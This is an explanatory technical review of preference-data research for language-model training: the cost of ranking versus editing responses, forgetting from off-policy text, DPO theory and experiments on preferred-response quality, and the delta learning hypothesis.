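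Kreutzer and colleagues also made a rare comparison at equal effort. They trained one translation model on all the marked sentences and another on a fifth as many corrected ones, which had taken about as long to produce. They then measured how much editing the translations needed to match a reference, so lower scores are better. The original model scored 58.6, the model trained on corrections 57.9, and the model trained on markings 57.4. Training on all the corrections, which took five times the effort, also gave 57.4. The differences are small and the model is old, but an hour of marking improved it at least as much as an hour of correcting.

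Professional editors' timings give a rough lower bound on how long rewriting takes. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight editors correcting English sentences with as few changes as possible. They averaged 31 seconds per sentence, or about 27 seconds if an automatic grammar tool had made a first pass. At that rate, between 1.6 and 1.9 seconds per word, correcting the grammar of a 200-word response would take five or six minutes, not including fact-checking. Rewording added the most time, and deciding whether a sentence needed a change also took substantial time.

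Many of these averages are probably too low for planning. Vadehra and colleagues dropped corrections that took more than 250 seconds, Scheurer and colleagues ignored anything over seven minutes, and CH-Wang and colleagues also removed outliers. Excluding long times is a sensible way to filter out breaks, but it also removes some of the hard cases that made ranking so expensive at StepFun.

*Beemo* (2024), a collection of model responses edited by experts, paid its editors about $20 an hour and advised them to change between 20% and 40% of each response. At that rate, based on StepFun's mean times, ranking would cost $3.80 per prompt, post-editing $3.95 and token-level correction $2.86.

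These figures don't include edits that someone has to redo. Wang and colleagues had both a bad and a good edit for 3,274 HelpSteer3 responses, all of them to general or scientific prompts. The finished dataset has 6,044 edited responses in those subjects, so NVIDIA may have paid twice for a large share of them. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones left the length almost unchanged. The team attributes this to annotators' incentive to cut, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

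### Does hand-edited text make training worse?

Rewriting may have another cost that doesn't appear on a timesheet. A person's wording can be unlike anything the model would have produced, which makes the response more strongly off-policy. Yang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

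Here π is the probability the model gives to each token y_t, given the prompt x and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 100%. The model's own drafts averaged 1.171, or a typical probability of about 85% per token. The best-ranked drafts scored 1.161 and the token-corrected answers 1.181, both within the ordinary variation between samples. Post-edited answers scored 1.596, which is 36% higher than the model's own drafts and corresponds to a typical probability of about 63% per token.

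High perplexity could matter because training on unfamiliar text may damage abilities the model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), models that handle images and text forgot less when trained on reasoning sampled during their own reinforcement learning than when trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. The sampled reasoning had lower perplexity under the original model.

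Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. SFT on a larger model's answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own current outputs. They argue that imitation moves probability towards the new text, taking some of it from old abilities, whereas learning from its own samples lets a model adjust answers it can already give.

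Their results also suggest that low perplexity alone doesn't minimize forgetting. SFT on correct answers sampled from the initial model, which should be about as familiar to that model as text can be, still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting fell substantially when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Token-corrected answers stay close to the model that wrote them, but that model changes as soon as training begins, and an annotation team can't easily correct new answers for every pass.

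Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that off-policy text is the main cause of forgetting. They repeated several of these experiments with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. When they taught a Qwen model to use tools, these gentler settings reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on older tasks. In the case where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting, SFT with different settings matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting.

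Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that it reduced both the gain and the forgetting. Joshi and colleagues searched more widely and chose settings by their effect on old and new tasks together. Their result is strong evidence that training on off-policy text need not cause forgetting, though on-policy training tolerated a wider range of settings.

The summarization experiment is closer to the choice between human and model rewriting. GPT-3 assigned lower probability to human-written summaries than to summaries that a model had revised using human feedback, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.61 against 1.37 (higher means less probable). Yet Scheurer and colleagues found that SFT on 5,000 examples of either type gave almost the same result. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 35.4% of the time after training on human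 text and 36.0% after training on model revisions. By one measure, the model trained on human text had even changed less from the original model.

The 36% rise in perplexity is therefore a reason to check for forgetting, but not evidence that it will occur. These training experiments mostly tested SFT or reinforcement learning on new tasks, and none used hand-edited preference pairs. A team that uses post-edited responses can start with a low learning rate and test both the model's older abilities and the new one. This costs far less than asking annotators to avoid their own words.

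## Does improving the preferred response help most?

Correcting one response can take as long as ranking four, so annotators need to spend that time on the response that improves the model most. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues argue that this is the preferred response, based on a mathematical analysis of DPO and a set of training experiments. The experiments are the stronger evidence, because the mathematics alone doesn't show that either response matters more.

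### Excellent answers have to be in the data

The analysis starts with coverage, meaning whether the dataset contains the kind of response the developer wants the model to write. If an excellent answer to some prompt appears in none of the pairs, then according to the coverage theorem, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged. The loss contains only the responses in the pairs, so it has no term that raises the probability of an absent one. On this view, making the dispreferred responses worse can't compensate for a missing excellent answer.

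According to a companion result, a response in the data gains probability if it wins its comparisons more often than the model's current rewards predict, and loses probability if it wins less often. Before training, all the rewards are zero, so the predicted win rate is 50%. A mediocre response therefore gains probability if it usually beats its partner, while a good response loses probability if it is usually paired with a better one.

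In Llama 3's edited data, for example, when an annotator improved a preferred response, the original ranked above the dispreferred response but below the edit. Because the original won half its comparisons, the first training step in this analysis raises the edit, lowers the dispreferred response and leaves the original where it was.

The coverage theorem assumes that training can adjust each response separately. In real models it can't, because different responses share words and parameters, and their probabilities must add up to one. As Cho and colleagues point out, when the two responses in a pair lose probability overall, responses outside the data must gain it. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO has no performance guarantee if the data covers only some of the possible responses, since the trained model may write ones that nobody compared. An excellent answer that is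 missing from the data can therefore become more or less likely during training, but nothing in the data directs training to make it more likely.

Even full coverage isn't enough if the model can't adjust every answer freely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Its toy model has a single parameter, which can make the middle answer more likely only by making the best one less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 48%. With fifty comparisons between the middle and worst answers and five of each other pair, the best answer got 21%, the lowest of the three. A language model has far more parameters, so the conflict should be milder. But a dataset in which mostly mediocre answers beat bad ones could still shift a model toward worse answers, even if it includes some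 excellent ones.

Editing is only one way to improve coverage. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) extends the argument to prompts, since better-written prompts raise the quality of both the best and the worst responses a model samples. Rewriting an unclear prompt may sometimes be a cheaper way to get a good preferred response than correcting an answer to it.

### What the formula implies

Pan and colleagues also derive a formula for the model that minimizes the DPO loss:

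$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_w is how often a response appears as the preferred one, π_l is how often it appears as the dispreferred one, and π_ref is the reference model's probability, as before. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. Training raises the probability of responses that appear more often on the preferred side than on the dispreferred side. The derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws, but it doesn't require annotators' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

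To see what each kind of editing does, suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A is excellent, B is ordinary and C is bad. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and β is 1.

| Data | Preferred responses (A, B, C) | Dispreferred responses (A, B, C) | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispreferred responses come from the reference model | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.30 |
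| Better preferred responses | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Worse dispreferred responses | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Worse dispreferred responses, hardly ever A | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.39, 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the top two rows, the dispreferred distribution equals the reference distribution, so the two cancel and the trained model copies the preferred distribution. Pan and colleagues emphasize this case, which supports the intuition that a model won't become much better than its preferred responses.

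In the third row, A's weight is 0.1 × 0.30/0.05 = 0.60, B's is 0.6 × 0.60/0.35 = 1.03, and C's is 0.3 × 0.10/0.60 = 0.05. Dividing A's weight by the total of 1.68 gives 0.36. Doubling the share of bad answers on the dispreferred side achieved little, while doubling the share of excellent answers on the preferred side raised A to 0.60.

But the bottom row beats both. It differs from the row above only in that 4% of the dispreferred responses are B instead of A. This change more than doubles A's probability, but if A, B and C score 10, 6 and 2, it lowers the average dispreferred score only from 3.80 to 3.64. The result depends heavily on how rarely excellent answers appear on the dispreferred side, and an average quality score barely reflects that. An annotator could produce this change without rewriting, by finding excellent answers wrongly marked as dispreferred.

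The formula alone therefore doesn't favour the preferred side. To conclude that improving preferred responses helps more, Pan and colleagues must also assume that sets of dispreferred responses differ mainly in answers that are rare on the preferred side. For example, suppose C is really two bad answers, each with half of C's probability. If the first answer's share of the bad dispreferred responses rises from half to five-sixths, A's probability falls only from 0.30 to 0.28.

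This premise is reasonable when a developer chooses between poor responses from a pool, since none of them is likely to match an excellent answer. It is harder to apply to edited text. The formula treats a near miss and the excellent answer it resembles as separate responses, but the two share most of their words, so lowering the probability of one in a real model can also affect the other.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, turned the problem round. They assumed that the preferred responses come from the reference model itself and asked which dispreferred responses would take DPO to a chosen target. Their answer is

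$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

where π* is the target. In the three-answer example, preferred responses no better than the model's own (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) can still produce a model that writes A 60% of the time. The dispreferred responses would need to be about 0.6% A, 36% B and 63% C. Won and colleagues confirmed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO reaches the target with such data. In practice a developer doesn't know the target distribution, so this is more of a counterexample than a recipe. It does show that nothing in DPO's mathematics makes the preferred side more important in general.

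### How far the formula is from real training

The example sets β to 1, but developers usually set it between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and A's probability exceeds 99.9% in all four rows of the table, so the datasets have nearly the same optimum. Real training stops long before reaching that optimum, so at realistic settings, how the model changes during training matters more than the optimum itself.

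Independence is also a strong assumption. If the preferred and dispreferred responses in the top row were independent draws, 42% of the pairs would contain the same answer twice and 13% would have the worse answer marked as preferred. Annotators rank two responses to the same prompt in order to avoid such pairs. A response and its edited version are even less independent.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives a version that doesn't need independence, because it uses the odds that people prefer one response to the other:

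$$\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\left(\frac{p(a \succ b \mid x)}{p(b \succ a \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With independent draws, this reduces to the formula above. But if a scorer always ranks a above b, the denominator on the right is zero and there is no finite optimum, so training would keep widening the difference for as long as it ran. This happens in datasets that a single reward model has ranked, including the ones Pan and colleagues built, and when every edit counts as better than its original.

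### When DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning

The remaining theoretical result concerns a particular way of running DPO. The preferred responses stay fixed, and the model in training writes new dispreferred responses at every step. With a small β, Pan and colleagues show that the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

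The first term in the bracket is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred responses. The second penalizes moving away from the reference model.

The dispreferred responses have no effect on average because the model wrote them. While the rewards are small, the weight on each pair stays close to its starting value of one half. With equal weights, training pushes down each of the model's answers in proportion to how often the model writes it. These pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to one, which leaves only the upward push on the preferred responses.

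The approximation is less reliable for long responses. A response's log-ratio is summed over its tokens, so it can become large even if each token's probability changes only slightly. If the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the dispreferred one's by 20 and β is 0.1, the weight is 0.12 instead of 0.5.

Pan and colleagues compared this kind of DPO with further SFT on the same preferred responses. On prompts from UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The starting model scored 12.7, so the two methods improved on it by similar amounts on each dataset. On four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than one point.

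Their other results complicate the conclusion that the preferred responses account for nearly all of the benefit. Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, with the same preferred responses and fixed dispreferred responses of the worst quality, beat SFT on all five benchmarks. The lead was small on AlpacaEval 2 (36.5 against 35.8) but larger on tests of knowledge (64.8 against 61.6), instruction following (77.4 against 74.1) and truthfulness (62.2 against 57.1). SFT used a higher learning rate, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it still suggests that contrasting a good response with a bad one helps more than training on the good one alone.

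Studies of self-play support the same conclusion. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, a method that pairs fixed preferred responses with the model's own answers. The paper already included a version of Pan and colleagues' formula for this case. The starting model had already undergone SFT on a dataset that contained the same preferred responses, yet SPIN raised its average benchmark score by 2.66% in the first round and 1.32% in the next. This is probably because SPIN samples dispreferred responses only once per round. After a few steps, the model differs from the one that wrote them, so the downward pushes no longer cancel out.

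Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that, under SPIN, the preferred responses ended up less probable than the generated ones despite having higher rewards. SFT would have directly raised the probability of the preferred responses.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on programming tasks in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They trained Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using correct solutions from GPT-4o as the preferred responses throughout and varying only the dispreferred ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the preferred responses gave a success rate of 60.9%. DPO with gibberish as the dispreferred responses gave the same rate, as one would expect if the model were learning only from the preferred responses.

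DPO with the model's own failed solutions as the dispreferred responses scored 58.2%, worse than training that ignored the dispreferred side. The same was true at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but at 72 billion the two methods were level. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Cai and colleagues kept only failed solutions and didn't refresh them during training. But most practical datasets are also filtered and not refreshed during training, and in this one the source of the dispreferred responses clearly mattered.

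### Varying one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues ran their main experiments on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through SFT but no preference training. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, and checked that none had appeared in the SFT data. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B sorted each prompt's five responses into tiers, from "best" to "worst".

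The team then held the quality of one response in each pair fixed and varied the quality of the other. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three training runs. The average reward-model scores were −0.93 for the best responses, −3.22 for high, −4.18 for medium, −4.90 for low and −8.54 for worst.

| Preferred / dispreferred | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | GSM8K (maths) |
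|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

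On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the preferred responses matters much more than that of the dispreferred ones. Raising the preferred responses from low to best added 10.7 points, whereas lowering the dispreferred responses from high to worst added 2.9. The preferred responses had the larger effect even though they changed less, improving by 4.0 points on the reward model's scale while the dispreferred responses got worse by 5.3. Per point of change on that scale, the effect was about five times as large for the preferred responses.

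The results were less one-sided on the other benchmarks. Improving the preferred response helped more than lowering the quality of the dispreferred one on knowledge (3.4 points against 2.3) and truthfulness (6.1 against 3.5). Lowering the quality of the dispreferred response helped slightly more on instructions (1.4 against 0.9) and maths (1.4 against 1.1), though differences this small could easily be noise.

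Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend when only the dispreferred responses vary. This fits the Open Assistant 2 results, where AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 19.2 to 20.9 in no clear order. On UltraFeedback, however, conversation, knowledge and instruction following all improved modestly but steadily as the dispreferred responses got worse.

Better preferred responses also reduced some losses without preventing them. On Open Assistant 2, instruction following fell from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7 after DPO, whichever responses the team used.

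The worst model trained on UltraFeedback scored 25.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while the best model trained on Open Assistant 2 scored 20.9, even though the Open Assistant 2 model's preferred responses had a higher average score (−3.00 against −4.90). UltraFeedback had nine times as many prompts, so its models also trained for nine times as many steps. The prompts and response sources differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of labelling more pairs, but it does suggest that good preferred responses can't fully compensate for a small dataset.

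### Separating quality from the gap

Improving the preferred response also widens the preference gap, so the experiments above do not show whether the model benefits from the higher quality or the wider gap. Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two effects.

They first compared datasets with similar gaps. With a gap of about 3.5 points, the dataset with better preferred responses gave the 8.7-point advantage on AlpacaEval 2 mentioned earlier. With a gap of about 1.4 points, the advantage was 7.1 points (28.4 against 21.3). The dispreferred responses in those datasets were also better, so these gains come from changing both the preferred and dispreferred responses.

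They then kept the same preferred responses and swapped in worse dispreferred ones. Widening the gap between the two from 1.92 to 3.54 points added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Without an estimate of the variation between runs, it is hard to be sure that either gain is real.

Two pairs of the six datasets allow a cleaner test of the preferred side, because the datasets within each pair differ only in their preferred responses. In one pair, raising the average score of the preferred responses from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.9 points, from 21.3 to 29.2. In the other, raising the average from −3.56 to −2.98 increased the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.2 points, from 28.4 to 31.6. These gains are the paper's best evidence for its main claim, at least for general conversation.

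The wider gap between the two responses can't explain much of the gain in these comparisons, because widening it by making the dispreferred response worse had little effect. The benefit of a better preferred response also helps explain why sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst works well, since a larger pool is likely to contain a better best response. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

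### Adding the model's own responses

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced some of the UltraFeedback responses with on-policy ones. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and selected the one the reward model scored highest.

With the best preferred responses, replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, the highest in the paper. Replacing 20% gave a score of 39.2. The maths score rose by more than a point, but the truthfulness score fell by about two.

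With poorer preferred responses, the reported gain at 10% was only 1.9 points, from 25.8 to 27.7. Even that may be too high, because the 25.8 baseline is the score for low-quality preferred responses, while the average quality listed beside it is that of the medium-quality ones, which scored 26.7. With 26.7 as the baseline, the gain is 1.0 point.

Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy responses amplify the benefit of good preferred responses but can't replace them. Their results may equally show that dispreferred responses matter. In their procedure, a new response becomes the preferred one if it outscores the current preferred response, and otherwise replaces the dispreferred one. But they also say that the preferred responses were the same in each comparison. If so, the 4.9-point gain came entirely from changing a tenth of the dispreferred responses, and it was larger than the gain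 from making every dispreferred response in the dataset much worse.

### One scorer and no editing

All of these experiments rely on a single reward model to score quality, and its scores may disagree with the original human or model labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public datasets with a reward model and found that the preferred response got the higher score in only 70–80% of UltraFeedback's pairs.

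Pan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They used a reward model to score responses from many sources on one scale, and they tested that choice on 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge ranked the responses differently. Training on the reward model's rankings gave better results than training on the judge's. This is useful evidence that the reward model's scores predict which data works better for training, but it doesn't show that a human annotator who tries to improve a response would raise its score.

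The scorer may also explain why improving the preferred response has its largest advantage on AlpacaEval 2. In that benchmark, a language model judges which of two answers is better overall, which is close to what the reward model estimates. Selecting responses that the reward model scores highly should therefore help most there. The advantage disappears on the maths and instruction-following tests, which check answers against fixed criteria.

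The larger problem for an annotation team is that nobody edited these responses. The best and low responses to a prompt could come from different models and differ in structure, style and content. The 4.0-point difference in their scores may be larger than a person could achieve by correcting an existing draft. But an edit can fix exactly the fault that matters, which choosing among existing responses can't guarantee. The results show that better preferred responses are valuable, but not how much an hour spent improving them would help.

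### Does the result hold elsewhere?

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already argued that DPO is more sensitive to the preferred response, and it discarded pairs in which that response was poor. Filtering takes no annotation time, so it is a sensible baseline for any plan to edit poor preferred responses. Nobody appears to have repeated Pan and colleagues' full experiment with another scorer or with human edits.

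In the closest study, *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems. The dispreferred responses always came from the same three-billion-parameter model, while the preferred responses came from progressively stronger models with up to 49 billion parameters.

Stronger preferred responses steadily improved performance in science and programming but barely changed it in maths, the subject of the training data. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model was already too good at maths to gain much more. The dispreferred responses stayed the same, so the quality gap widened as the preferred responses improved. Unlike Pan and colleagues' study, this one therefore can't separate the effect of better preferred responses from that of a wider gap.

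Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quality of the preferred responses limits how good the model can become. SFT on answers from a weak seven-billion-parameter model made their model worse, but DPO improved it when those same answers were the preferred responses and were paired with even weaker ones. The improvement was similar to that from DPO on answers by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This effect, called delta learning, means that a preferred response can be useful even if the model should not imitate it.

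Lee and colleagues also varied whether each response reached the correct final answer. On science questions, using a correct preferred response instead of an incorrect one added between 0.1 and 0.2 points, while using an incorrect dispreferred response instead of a correct one added about 0.5. These differences are tiny and may be noise, but they don't suggest that improving the preferred response helps more.

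The contrast with AlpacaEval 2 is probably due largely to the starting model. Pan and colleagues' model scored only 12.7 in general conversation, so better answers could improve it a lot, while Lee and colleagues' model already solved about 71% of its maths problems. Improving preferred responses is likely to help most where the model's answers are still clearly worse than those annotators can write.

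## How wide does the gap between the two responses need to be?

If delta learning works, annotators may not need to write excellent preferred responses, as long as the dispreferred ones are clearly worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) named the idea and tested it at length in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that preference training on some pairs can make a model better than the preferred response, even when that response is no better than the model's own and SFT on it doesn't help. They don't claim that every gap has this effect, and some of their pairs made the model worse.

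### Learning from two weak responses

In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer before training. They then trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
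| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples. DPO trained it to use more headings, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. A gap can therefore push a model well past both responses in the pair, since the pair shows which direction to move but not where to stop. Annotators whose edits always make answers slightly longer or more cautious might cause a similar overshoot.

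Improving a model's quality is harder than changing its use of headings. In another experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, so the preferred answers only matched the model's existing quality. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be noise, but reversing the pairs did move the score in the opposite direction.

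DPO and SFT differed more sharply on UltraFeedback. The team removed every response from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained the eight-billion-parameter model on what was left. From a starting average of 63.9, the model fell to 56.1 with SFT on the preferred responses but rose to 64.5 with DPO on the pairs.

### Matching Tülu 3 with answers from small models

The larger test used Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. Its preference data came from a pool of strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored their responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced all the responses. For each prompt, they took the preferred response from one small model and the dispreferred response from an even smaller one in the same family. They assumed the larger model's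 response was better, so they didn't have the pairs scored.

| Preference data | Preferred model's own average | Average after training (11 benchmarks) | AlpacaEval 2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 32.8 |

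The best small-model pairs matched the original Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated their preferred responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The same pairing also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, another open model (55.0 against 54.8).

The preferred responses were not "weak" in every domain. Qwen 3B had about the same average score as the starting model, but it scored twice as high on competition maths (63.1 against 31.2) and much lower on general reasoning (57.6 against 69.2). In maths, the starting model was learning from better answers than its own, so its improvement there needs no special hypothesis.

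Qwen 1.5B is a stricter test because its average was 11.4 points below the starting model's. Training on its answers still added 2.1 points. About two-fifths of that gain came from competition maths, where Qwen 1.5B beat the starting model. On instruction following and general reasoning, where Qwen 1.5B was more than 20 points worse, training added 1.2 and 1.6 points. Delta learning seems to occur here, but its effect is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

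A model that gives better responses overall can also be worse on another trait. Qwen 3B was easier to trick into harmful answers than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1 on tests of resistance. Training on Qwen 3B's answers as the preferred responses lowered the Tülu model's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts probably caused much of the fall. Still, an annotator who edits one response has more control over what changes than a team that pairs responses from two models, because the pairing includes every other difference between the models.

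### How much of a gap is enough?

Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. The trained model's performance rose with the average gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's original data followed the same pattern.

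The 0.55 figure is an average over a dataset, so individual pairs can have smaller gaps. If half the pairs differed by one point and the rest didn't differ at all, the average would be 0.5. The labels don't have to be perfect either. They assumed that Qwen 3B's answer was always better than Qwen 1.5B's, and GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of pairs. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a trained model with an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

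Three pairings departed from the trend. Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B helped less than its gap predicted, probably because the preferred responses were so much worse than the starting model's. Training on Qwen 72B over 32B and on 72B over 14B made the model worse than it was before. In both cases, training lowered the probability of both the preferred and the dispreferred responses. Because both were far better than the model's own responses, training may have taught the model to avoid good answers.

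The team also examined the quality of the preferred responses, using the best dataset for each preferred model. DPO gains rose until the preferred model was about as good as the starting model, then barely changed. SFT improved the starting model only when the responses came from a stronger model, and the gains grew as that model got stronger. Still, DPO with preferred responses from a 3B model beat SFT on responses from a 72B model.

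Choosing the best dataset favours the largest models, since the 72B model had six possible partners and the 3B model had two. The levelling-off is more convincing because the 72B responses gained little despite this advantage.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of delta learning for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. In their setting, a classifier is a high-dimensional vector, and the angle between it and the true classifier's vector determines its accuracy. For example, an angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy.

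Two teachers label the same points, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. Each training step moves the student's arrow, on average, towards the better teacher's arrow and away from the worse one's. Both teachers' arrows point partly towards the truth and partly towards their own errors. The better teacher's arrow points more towards the truth, so subtracting one from the other leaves a push in the right direction plus some leftover error. The student improves, at least at first, if

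$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Here α_w, α_l and α_0 are the cosines of the angles between the true arrow and the arrows of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, respectively. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means guessing. The term s measures how much the leftover error overlaps with the student's existing errors. It is usually close to zero, because unrelated arrows are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The condition does not require either teacher to be better than the student.

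In the team's example, the student has 80% accuracy and the two teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

However, the improvement can be tiny. If the errors don't overlap at all, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2%. If training continued indefinitely, its accuracy would fall towards 57% as it absorbed the teachers' errors. The proof also assumes the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. The proof shows how two weak teachers can help a stronger student, but it gives little reason to expect large gains.

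### Gaps between models and gaps within a pair

Two response pairs from the same two models can differ widely in their quality gaps. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the difference in ability between the two models from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. To measure the difference in quality, they had a language model rate each piece of mathematical reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities: step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before), the use of facts in the problem, the overall plan, the accuracy of calculations and the amount of padding.

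Using a stronger model to write the preferred responses widened the gap on all five. With the same 3B model writing the dispreferred responses, the average gap in step coherence was 0.96 when a 7B model wrote the preferred responses and 2.08 when a 49B model did.

The team also took both responses from the same 4B model, to remove the difference between models. They used 3,500 maths problems and built pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect final answers. The model being trained scored about 71.1% in maths at the start. Its score rose most, to 73.0%, when the pairs preferred correct answers to incorrect ones, and least, to 71.9%, when both answers were incorrect. It also rose when the pairs preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one.

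Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That is plausible, since a sound solution can end with a slip and a poor one can reach the right number by luck. But they kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which could produce a small gain even if the pairs were uninformative, so it is unclear how much of a one- or two-point improvement comes from the reasoning.

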